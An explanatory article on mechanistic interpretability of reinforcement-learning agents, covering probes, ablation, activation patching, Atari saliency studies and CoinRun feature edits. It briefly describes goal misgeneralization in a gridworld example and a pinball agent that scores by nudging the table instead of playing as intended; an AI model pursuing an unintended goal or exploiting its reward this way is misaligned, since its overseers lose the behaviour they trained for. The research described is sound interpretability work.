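# Mechanistic interpretability of game-playing and gridworld agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

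## What does it mean to explain how a trained agent works?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained neural network, including which quantities the network computes between input and output and how its parts combine them. Most of this work concerns language models, but a smaller literature applies it to agents, which are networks that choose actions in a game or a simulated world. Most of these agents are trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered network improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Such agents play Atari games from the screen image, solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles, and beat the best human players at Go and chess.

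The people who train an agent choose the reward, the layout of the network and the rule that updates its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes), but not the computation that results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from the point that people specify how models learn but still have to find out what the models learn.

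Good performance does not show how an agent works. Suppose an agent has learned to reach a green door, and in every training level the door was on the north wall. The agent may head for green things, for doors, or north, since all of these produce the same moves in training. If it heads north in a new level and misses the door, that is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. Moving the door is enough to expose this without examining the network, but it does not show how the network locates the door, whether it plans a route in advance, or what will happen in a level nobody has tried. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the network that carry the relevant quantities and the steps that turn them into an action, precisely enough for an experiment to prove it wrong.

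### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state *s*, such as an arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns a reward *r* and a new state. The policy, written π(a|s), gives each possible action a probability in the present state. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards

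r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it goes on following its policy. Reward and value often come apart. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate five moves later earns nothing on the move itself, yet it leads to a state of very high value.

In model-free training the agent has no simulator in which to try out a move before making it. It acts, sees what happens and adjusts. The common version is actor-critic training, which learns two things together: a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). An introduction on InformIT, a technical publisher's site, gives the motive. Many tasks pay a reward only on success, and the critic turns that rare signal into feedback at every step. In outline, after each action the algorithm computes

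advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new state. Say the critic's estimate was 0.4 before the move and 0.7 after it, with no reward in between and γ set to 1. The advantage is +0.3, the move turned out better than expected, and the update makes it more probable next time. The critic's old estimate also shifts towards 0.7. No term in this update rewards planning as such, so any plan inside a model-free agent arose because it helped to collect reward.

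*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a board-game program that learns differently. It uses the rules of the game to search. One network gives a policy and a value for any position, and Monte Carlo tree search runs that network many times before each move. Each simulation follows a path down the tree of possible continuations, preferring moves that the policy favors, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network's value head estimates how well the player will do from there, and the search passes that score back up the branch. After several hundred simulations, the program counts how many began with each possible move.

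Those visit counts become the lesson. If 800 simulations split 400, 300 and 100 among three moves, the training target for the policy is 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The value head learns to predict the final result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the quantity that training minimizes is

(z − v)² − Σ (search share of move) × log(policy probability of move)

with *v* the predicted value. The program plays itself, trains on the games, and plays again with the improved network. So the policy learns to give in a single pass roughly what a search would have recommended, and one may fairly wonder whether some of the search has ended up inside the network. The judgment packed into each pass is considerable. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played.

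Othello-GPT and similar models differ from agents trained by reinforcement learning because they learn only to predict the next move in written records of games, with no reward for winning. A representation of the board found inside such a model is therefore evidence more about prediction than about the pursuit of a goal.

### Inside the networks

For each input, a network computes fresh numbers called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

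A convolutional layer arranges its activations in channels, which are parallel grids with one number per board or image location. To compute a new channel, the layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across the previous layer's channels. With a 3×3 kernel, each square's new number depends on that square and its eight neighbors. The same kernel applies everywhere, so a network that learns to detect a pattern in one corner can also detect it in the others. Each layer combines information from only a small neighborhood, so information takes many layers to cross a large board.

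Recurrent networks add a hidden state, a set of activations that carries over from one step to the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a convolutional example, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each of its three layers has a hidden state of 32 channels laid out over the board, and gates that control how much of the old state is kept and how much new information is added. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence, and keeps the hidden state for the next move. If training produces an intention, the network can store it in this hidden state.

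Transformers work on a list of positions. In a language model these are words or pieces of words; in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero they are the 64 squares of the board. Each position has a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every component reads from that vector and adds its result back:

stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

An attention head moves information between positions, weighting each source position by a learned relevance score. The MLP, a small network, then processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, so a researcher can examine what one head contributed. Individual contributions are harder to separate in a network whose gates multiply signals together.

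Whatever the architecture, the policy usually outputs one raw score per action, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Probabilities compress differences near 0 and 1, so researchers often measure an intervention's effect in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. If an ablation cuts a move's probability from 50% to 20%, the log-odds fall from log(1) = 0 to log(0.25) ≈ −1.39, a drop of about 1.39. A fall from 99% to 97% is only 2 percentage points, but it lowers the log-odds by about 1.12. Adding 2 to one move's logit, with the others fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly 2 in every position. The same change can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

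Crude damage to a network tends to flatten its output, which lowers the log-odds of a confident choice regardless of what the damaged part was doing. A large drop in log-odds is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison.

### Tools that read activations

Most of these tools were developed on language models. Barez and colleagues note that circuit analysis began with convolutional image networks, but that few large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks exist and recurrent networks raise further questions. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

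A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Researchers fit a probe to known values of the quantity in some positions and test it on other positions. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any later layer uses it. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

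High probe accuracy may not reflect anything the network learned. A convolutional network with random weights still preserves much of the information about the board, and a probe can often recover it. The probe should therefore also be tested on an untrained network of the same design. If it finds the goal with 92% accuracy in the trained network and 90% in the untrained one, training has contributed little. Another control trains the probe on random labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, called selectivity, helps identify a probe flexible enough to fit anything. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works, because a powerful one may compute the answer itself.

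The logit lens applies the network's final output head directly to an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. In a game-playing network, this gives the move the agent would choose if computation stopped at that layer, and repeating it across layers can show one move overtaking another. However, the head was trained to decode the last layer. Earlier layers may store the same information in a different format, and the lens then gives a garbled result even though the information is there.

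Sparse autoencoders start without a list of things to look for. They address a common nuisance: single channels or neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. The autoencoder rewrites an activation vector *h* as a combination *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* says how strongly each is active. Training minimizes

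‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in *z*, so that only a few of its entries are nonzero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the positions that activate each feature and try to name it. The result is a model of the network and has its own errors. Retraining this model from a different random start can yield different features, and a feature with an obvious name may have no effect on what the agent does.

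### Tools that change activations

Everything described so far is observation. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these techniques to non-experts, also separates observation from intervention, contrasting the logit lens, which reads a network's internal state, with activation patching, which changes it.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. Setting the activation to zero is common, although a zero can still carry information to later layers. Replacing it with its average over many inputs is a bit more principled. Either way, later layers may receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and the agent may then fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components is a sensible control.

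Activation patching is more targeted. For example, researchers can choose two chess positions that differ only in the placement of one pawn, where the pawn changes the best move. They run the network on the first position and save its activations, then run it on the second, overwriting the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output swings towards the first position's move, that place carries information about the difference. Repeating this for every layer and square gives a map of where the information travels. Components that treat both positions alike, such as any that check which moves are legal, will not show up on the map, even if they are essential to the network.

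In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that activation patching can give different interpretability results depending on the metric and how the altered input is produced. They also report tentative evidence that some alterations push a model outside its normal range of behavior.

Steering adds to or rescales an agent's activations or weights to change its behavior in a predicted way. A typical method takes the difference between the average activations at positions where the agent goes left and at positions where it goes right, then adds a multiple of that difference vector during play. Success shows that the vector can influence behavior, but it is weaker evidence about the vector's normal role, because a large change can affect several features at once or produce the desired behavior through an unintended mechanism.

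### Two channels that record the same thing

These tools can give conflicting results, as a hypothetical example shows. An agent stands in the middle of a grid five columns wide, with the goal somewhere above it, and must step left or right. Two channels, A and B, both encode the goal's column. We can summarize each channel as a single number from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), where 0 is the agent's own column.

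Suppose first that only channel A affects the action, and that the log-odds of stepping right equal A. When the goal is far to the right, A and B are both 2, and the agent steps right with probability 88%. A linear probe recovers the goal's column perfectly from either channel, so probing can't show which one the agent uses. Ablation shows that it uses A, because setting A to zero lowers the log-odds from 2 to 0 and the probability to 50%, while setting B to zero changes nothing.

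The ablation set A to zero, which is the value A takes when the goal lies straight ahead, so it replaced the goal's column with a false one rather than erasing it.

If the agent is rewired so that both channels feed the action, and the log-odds equal whichever of A and B is farther from zero, then setting either channel to zero has no effect, because the other still supplies a 2. A researcher who ablates one channel at a time may therefore conclude that the agent ignores the goal's column, when the column is all it uses. Ablating both together lowers the probability to 50%, which reveals the mistake.

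Patching also gives the right answer in this case. In a level with the goal straight ahead, both channels are 0. Copying in A from the level with the goal far right raises the probability of stepping right to 88%, and copying in B alone does the same. But patching in this direction can also miss components. If the agent used whichever channel is nearer to zero, copying in one alone would do nothing, while single ablations would find both. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same argument with OR and AND gates. Copying intact activations into an altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behavior. Copying altered activations into an intact run tests whether it is necessary, which neither implies nor follows from sufficiency.

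Researchers have found this kind of redundancy in language models, where some backup components do little until another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a component that contributes 2 to the log-odds would lower them by only 0.6. The effect would still be visible, but a ranking of components by ablation effect would place this one much too low.

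### Reading the weights

All the methods above involve observing or perturbing a network on particular inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them is more likely to describe the network's procedure itself.

Suppose a 3×3 kernel connects a channel to itself across time steps, and its only large weight is on the left-hand neighbor. Then each square becomes active if the square to its left was active one step earlier, so activity spreads rightward one square per step. A researcher can see this from the kernel's nine weights without running the agent. If another channel is active at walls and connects to this one with a large negative weight, the spread stops at walls.

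Weights are rarely so easy to interpret. To understand a kernel, researchers must first know what its input and output channels represent, which usually takes probes or long inspection of activations. A layer with 32 input and 32 output channels has 1,024 kernels, few of which have a clear pattern. Gates and other nonlinear steps also make a weight's effect depend on what else is active, so an explanation based on the weights still has to be tested by intervening on the network.

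### Four grades of evidence

Claims about trained agents rest on very different kinds of support, and it helps to grade them.

1. Information can be decoded. A probe reads some quantity from the activations better than it does from an untrained network.
2. Changing the information changes behavior. Ablation, patching or steering moves the agent's choices in the way that the claim predicts, and by more than a comparable random change does.
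3. The weights that compute it are identified. Someone can point to the kernels or attention heads that produce the quantity and those that turn it into an action.
4. The account predicts behavior in new networks or new situations. It holds for agents trained from other random starts, or it forecasts what the agent will do in a level unlike those used to build the account.

In the first version of the invented agent, channel B reaches only the first grade, and channel A reaches the second. The third would require the actual weights that connect A to the policy, and the weights that detect the goal in the image and write its column into A.

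Research does not always proceed in this order. A steering experiment may work on unfamiliar levels even though no one understands the weights behind it, and a carefully traced circuit may be specific to one training run. Even a correct third-grade account can also leave out a good deal of what the agent does, since Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behavior it is meant to explain.

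The fourth grade is the hardest to fake. People who look long enough can find a pattern in almost any set of activations, and an intervention designed around that pattern will often seem to confirm it. Researchers can expose a wrong explanation by testing it on a newly trained network, or on a level built so that the explanation and its closest rival predict different moves.

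## What have studies of Atari agents shown?

Deep reinforcement learning achieved some of its first famous results on Atari games, and much of the early work on interpreting agents used the same games. For years the main tool was the saliency map, a heat map showing which parts of the screen most affect an agent's output. Researchers tested few of the many conclusions they drew from these maps.

### The deep Q-network

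Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Nature* in 2015. It learns a single function, Q(s, a), instead of an actor and a critic. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. The agent computes Q for every joystick action and takes the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random move.

One frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives the last four, in grayscale and shrunk to 84×84 pixels. Three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 channels, feed a layer of 512 units, which in turn feeds one output per action. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

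r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a move earns 1 point, γ is 0.99 and the best next action is worth 5, the target is 5.95. To keep learning stable, the algorithm trains on random draws from a store of past moves and computes the targets with an older copy of the network. It also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so a 1,000-point bonus counts no more than a single point.

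In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 activations of such a network's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states to see how the network organizes those states. They used t-SNE to plot each state as a point on a map, with states that have similar activations placed close together. They colored the map by features such as the ball's position and inspected the clusters by hand.

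In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel up one side so that the ball gets above the wall and scores quickly by bouncing around there. Three clusters on the map held states in which the agent was digging on the left, and once play entered them, it did not leave until the tunnel was complete. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the map separated states by oxygen level and by whether a diver was aboard, but having a diver did not raise the network's value estimate. The big rewards come from surfacing with six divers. This agent never collected more than two, and it scored about 5,000, while human experts reach about 100,000.

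Zahavy and colleagues concluded that a DQN learns an internal model of its game without being trained to. Their maps of the network's last hidden layer are weak support for that. The layer is one linear step away from the Q-values, so states with similar expected returns will tend to cluster whether or not the network represents tunnels. An automated version of the clustering beat 10,000 random groupings of the same states, but random groupings are easy to beat, and the comparison does not show what an untrained network would have produced. Their best evidence came from an emulator bug that sometimes let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave those states the high values of a finished tunnel, but it may have been responding to the ball's position above the wall, which is visible on the screen.

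Zahavy and colleagues also noticed that the displayed score affected the value estimates. In Breakout, the second wall of bricks looks the same as the first except for the score, and the best agents of the time stalled at around 450 points out of a possible 896. Perhaps their play had come to depend on the displayed score. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that could not see the score pixels.

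### Blurring the screen

Early saliency maps used gradients to show how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. The maps were often hard to read, partly because the most influential tiny change may not look like anything that happens in the game. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used a visible change instead. The method works on one frame at a time. The agents studied were actor-critic networks with a recurrent layer, not DQNs.

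1. Make a blurred copy of the frame.
2. Pick a location and blend the blurred copy into the original there. The new frame is I × (1 − M) + blurred I × M, where the mask M is largest at the chosen location and fades with distance.
3. Run the network on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames alone, and compute ½ Σ (logit before − logit after)² over the actions.
4. Repeat at every fifth pixel across and down, and lay the scores over the game image as a heat map. Doing the same with the value estimate gives a second map.

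Blurring the ball in Pong leaves a ball in the picture but makes its position uncertain, so a high score suggests that the position mattered. However, the map does not show whether a region supports an action or counts against it. If the logits for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, the score is 0.5 whether a blur lowers the first logit to 1 or raises it to 3. And if the blur lowered all three logits by 1, the score would be 1.5 even though softmax would return exactly the same probabilities.

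The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly highlighted the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic. They had previously assumed that it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. In Breakout, the value map quite suddenly highlighted the tunnel site and continued to do so until the tunnel was finished.

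Those interpretations of heat maps could not be checked against a known answer, so Greydanus and colleagues also built a test case that had one. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained networks to copy that agent's moves. Control networks got random hints. Both kinds reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In the saliency maps, however, the hint pixels were bright only for the networks that could exploit them. This is evidence that the method can find a shortcut, although these networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, and a fixed patch of pixels that encodes the right move is about the easiest shortcut to find.

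They then showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. After the plain videos, 35.5% chose the control agent. After the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did, a gain of seven people. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing.

### Seven training algorithms, one network design

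Most of this work examined one kind of agent on a few games. But *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games. Nearly all of these agents have convolutional layers of the same design. Five of the algorithms use gradients to train the network (DQN, its descendants Rainbow and Ape-X, and the policy-gradient methods A2C and IMPALA). The other two evolve the network's weights by random mutation and selection or a similar process.

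First-layer kernels in the gradient-trained networks sometimes resembled edge detectors, and they put more weight on the current frame than on the three before it. Kernels in the evolved networks were less regular and did not weight the current frame more heavily. A classifier could usually identify the training algorithm from game frames alone, but in Seaquest it often confused A2C with the two evolutionary methods because all three had learned the same mediocre strategy.

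Such and colleagues also found a unit in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent that responded to submarines in Seaquest. They spotted it by watching activations during play, then confirmed that submarines appeared in the image patches that activated it most. They found no such unit in the evolved networks, where activity looked more spread out. This evidence reaches only the first of the four grades.

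### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used another kind of heat map to study DQNs. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, is a form of attribution, which researchers also used on CoinRun agents. It starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2.

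In Video Pinball, the heat maps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers looked at the games, they found that this was because the agent never used them. It steered the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. It first sent the ball through one lane four times, which earns an extra ball, then moved the ball to another lane and scored there indefinitely. This is the most reliable finding in the paper because anyone can check it against the agent's moves.

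One study of Breakout saved 200 snapshots of a network during each of six training runs and applied every snapshot to the same frames. Relevance settled first on the ball, then on the paddle and, from about the fortieth or fiftieth snapshot, on the tunnel through the bricks. In a smaller network, with only one layer after the convolutional layers, relevance never shifted to the tunnel, and the network missed one ball in four.

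The tunnel's rising relevance shows that units with input from that region came to matter, but not that the gap itself did, so it does not establish that the networks had learned the tunnel's value. The tunnel is made of black pixels, whose value is zero, and under the usual rule an input of zero contributes nothing and receives no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule at the lowest layer, which distributes relevance according to the size of the weights, regardless of the pixel's value. Gradient maps of the same six networks gave the tunnel no weight, and the heat maps alone are not enough to determine which method is right.

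After losing a ball late in the game, the same Breakout agents could get stuck pushing the paddle against the right-hand wall without pressing the button that serves a new ball. They resumed play only after a random move.

### Editing the game instead of the picture

By then saliency maps were common in papers on trained agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims based on them from 11 papers. Forty explained the agent's behavior rather than only describing where the map was bright. Only three came with further experiments, which in one case were more saliency maps. Some claims could hardly be tested. One of their examples is a caption from Zahavy and colleagues in which a Seaquest diver is "misunderstood as an enemy", and no obvious experiment would show that the network had not misunderstood the diver.

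To remedy this, Atrey and colleagues wrote each claim in a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behavior. They then edited the game using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can move any object and the game draws the new frame properly, whereas blurring part of a frame produces an image the game would never draw. They trained A2C agents on two games and made gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps for each edited state.

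The first claim tested was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the bright spot on the saliency map should move with the tunnel, but it did not. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall was shifted left and grew when it was shifted right, and mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the map.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game a bit like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might use it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward varied with the edit, usually because it died early. The saliency of the score barely changed, so the saliency map could not have shown which edits would reduce the reward. The edits show that the score affects this agent's play, which lends some support to what Zahavy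 and colleagues suspected about a different game.

Finally, an enemy's saliency was only weakly correlated with its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had looked more salient to human viewers. This held for all five enemies across 1,000 frames, and the sign of the correlation was inconsistent. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was close to zero.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. That seems right, but the Breakout result counts only against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, and is compatible with the agent reliably aiming at its usual one. An agent that always digs on the same side doesn't need to learn to handle a mirrored wall, and the test measured where the saliency map was bright, not where the agent aimed. These tests also don't settle whether the Pong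 agent is replaying a memorized sequence of moves. Moving the ball in mid-flight would be a good test, since an agent that was doing so should miss.

*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), which builds attention masks into Atari agents, notes that interpretability has no standard benchmark and still relies on its masks being intuitively "clear and accurate". *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which is to test explanations against a differentiable version of the Atari console that provides a fully known ground truth.

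### Formulas for single neurons

Recent work on other control tasks goes beyond heat maps to explain individual neurons. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied small DQNs that play Blackjack and LunarLander, a simulated landing task. These are not Atari games, and the networks don't take screen images as input. The LunarLander agent receives eight numbers, such as height, speed and whether each leg is touching the ground.

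The method first cuts each continuous number into four ranges, placing the cuts where the agent's value estimate changes most. It then joins these ranges with *and*, *or* and *not*, and searches for the formula that best matches the states in which a given neuron is active. It measures the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. One LunarLander neuron matched "left leg down and right leg down" with a similarity of 0.984, and a Blackjack neuron matched "hand worth 17 to 21" with 0.92.

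High scores can be misleading. If a neuron is active in 95% of states, a formula that is always true scores 0.95. Another neuron reached 0.999 with a five-part formula covering rotation, sideways speed, leg contact and height, but that combination is harder to accept as a concept than "two legs on the ground".

Jiang and colleagues call their follow-up tests causal, but one of them does not isolate the neuron's effect. When they changed the Blackjack hand from 20 to 14, the neuron switched off and the agent switched from sticking to hitting. That edit changes the input to the whole network, and any competent player would hit on 14 against the same dealer's card. Testing whether this neuron matters would require switching it off while keeping the hand at 20. Its output weights are 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for hitting, so at its recorded activation of 2.04 it adds an estimated 0.43 to the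 advantage of sticking. Whether that decides the move depends on the rest of the layer.

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares learned features with human concepts in a game of sorting shapes into buckets, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the technique to a robot controller that works from camera images. Searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no comparable sparse-feature study of an Atari agent, and no work that traces an Atari agent's choices through its weights.

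### Why the weights are hard to read

Part of the difficulty is that most of a DQN's weights are specific to one location on the screen. By the layer sizes that Lapuschkin and colleagues list, a DQN with four actions has about 1.69 million connection weights, and 95% of them connect the last convolutional layer to the 512 units. The convolutional layers use the same kernels at every location, but these later connections have separate weights for each one. A tunnel on the left and a tunnel on the right can therefore affect the Q-values through entirely separate connections, which may be why saliency did not follow the tunnel in the edited Breakout games.

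The last convolutional layer is also coarse, with a 7×7 grid covering the whole screen. Each value in the grid depends on a patch 36 pixels wide, which can contain the ball, several bricks and part of the score at once. In a board game, by contrast, a researcher can at least ask what a channel does at a particular square.

Atari agents are also hard to experiment on. Such et al. point out that changing an original game's rules requires programming in 1970s assembly code, although the console's 1,024 bits of memory provide a complete record of the game state for training probes. Lapuschkin et al. found that a trained Breakout network gives its actions almost equal Q-values except when a falling ball nears the paddle, so averaging an ablation's effect over all frames could make an essential component look unimportant.

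Atari agents may not learn a simple algorithm. In a deterministic game, an agent can score well by memorizing sequences of actions, and a complete explanation of its weights might be mostly a long list of special cases.

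## Does a CoinRun agent represent the coin?

An agent can rely on memorization much less in CoinRun than in an Atari game, because a program generates every level afresh. CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The player starts at the left, gets past buzzsaws, enemies and lava pits, and collects a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analyzed an agent that completes more than 99% of CoinRun levels. One of the features they found in its network responds to coins. Other researchers later moved the coin elsewhere in the level, and agents trained in the ordinary way mostly ran past it. It is therefore unclear what the coin feature was doing in the original agent.

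The 2020 agent receives one 64×64 color image at a time and has no memory. The game paints two gray squares in the corner of the image, whose shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. The network has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and an output layer that produces nine action scores and a value estimate. The researchers trained the agent for about 2 billion steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. Since the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value estimate is in effect the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time it will take.

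### From 32 channels to a few features

Most of the analysis concerns the third convolutional layer, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the others. The researchers first reduced this layer's 32 channels to a few features. They took several thousand frames and built a table with one row for each location in each frame and one column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the table as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. One defines each feature as a mixture of channels, and the other gives the strength of each feature at each location. The researchers named the features by looking at the image patches where each was strongest, with names such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left".

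They could have filled the table with raw activations. Attributions worked better, because they favor channels that affect the value estimate over channels that merely respond to something. To compute them, the researchers scaled the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and added up each one's effect on the value estimate along the way. For an activation *a*,

attribution = a × (average of ∂V/∂a as the layer is scaled from 0 to 1)

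Suppose a coin detector has an activation of 2, and the value estimate rises by 0.1 as that activation goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. The gradient at 2 is zero, so an ordinary gradient map would assign the detector no attribution. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.05, and multiplying it by the activation gives an attribution of 0.1. A frame's attributions add up to the difference between its value estimate and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. The same calculation works for the score of any action.

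Hilton and colleagues laid these attributions over the game image in different colors, and could usually see what had gone wrong by replaying a failed level. In one level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. Because the agent had no memory, it drifted too far to the right and hit the buzzsaw when it came back into view. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Hilton and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and they note that an unlucky random draw from the policy often contributed to the failure.

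They also looked for steps with an unusually high or low advantage, where either something unexpected had happened or the value estimate was wrong. At one step, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall and registered as a coin. At another, it dropped from 94% to 85% because the gray-blue, crouching agent registered as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect play.

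### Blinding the agent to one hazard

To test two of these features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. If *v* is a feature's direction among the 32 channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the next layer's kernels by P, so that this layer could no longer read the feature. Most features lay close to a single channel, which makes the edit nearly the same as cutting the next layer's connections to that channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused each failure.

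| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The two edits are controls for each other, because both remove one direction from the same layer and each mainly affects the hazard it targets. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose after the enemy edit, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

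Removing the feature did only about 39% as much damage as making the buzzsaws invisible, and repeated edits raised this to about 50% before other abilities suffered. The edited agent could therefore still detect buzzsaws to some extent by other means, and this redundancy makes single ablations misleading.

This is good evidence of the second grade, and much better than the evidence from most Atari saliency studies. But both edits concerned hazards, so the only evidence for the coin feature comes from image patches and attribution.

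### The diversity hypothesis

The third layer locates objects, and their arrangement is what CoinRun varies from level to level. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and its rules never change. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorized combinations of colors, and later ones mixtures that Hilton and colleagues found hard to decipher. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop readable features for objects if the arrangement of objects varies enough in training, and will not otherwise. The same should hold for simpler things, such as visual patterns, and for more abstract ones, such as the game's rules. They reasoned that a network trained on a few levels can memorize them and gains nothing from a general buzzsaw detector.

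To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then rated eight features per network without being told how many levels it was trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows averages over the two networks, and the ratings are also averaged over the two researchers.

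| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value estimate was, and they stopped rating once the trend looked obvious. The design also can't separate the effect of diversity from that of generalization, because adding levels increased both. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also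 randomized how the objects look, to try to get another technique to work by adding visual variety. That technique generates an image to excite a chosen channel. It still produced clouds of color, which they took as a sign that the hypothesis may need refining.

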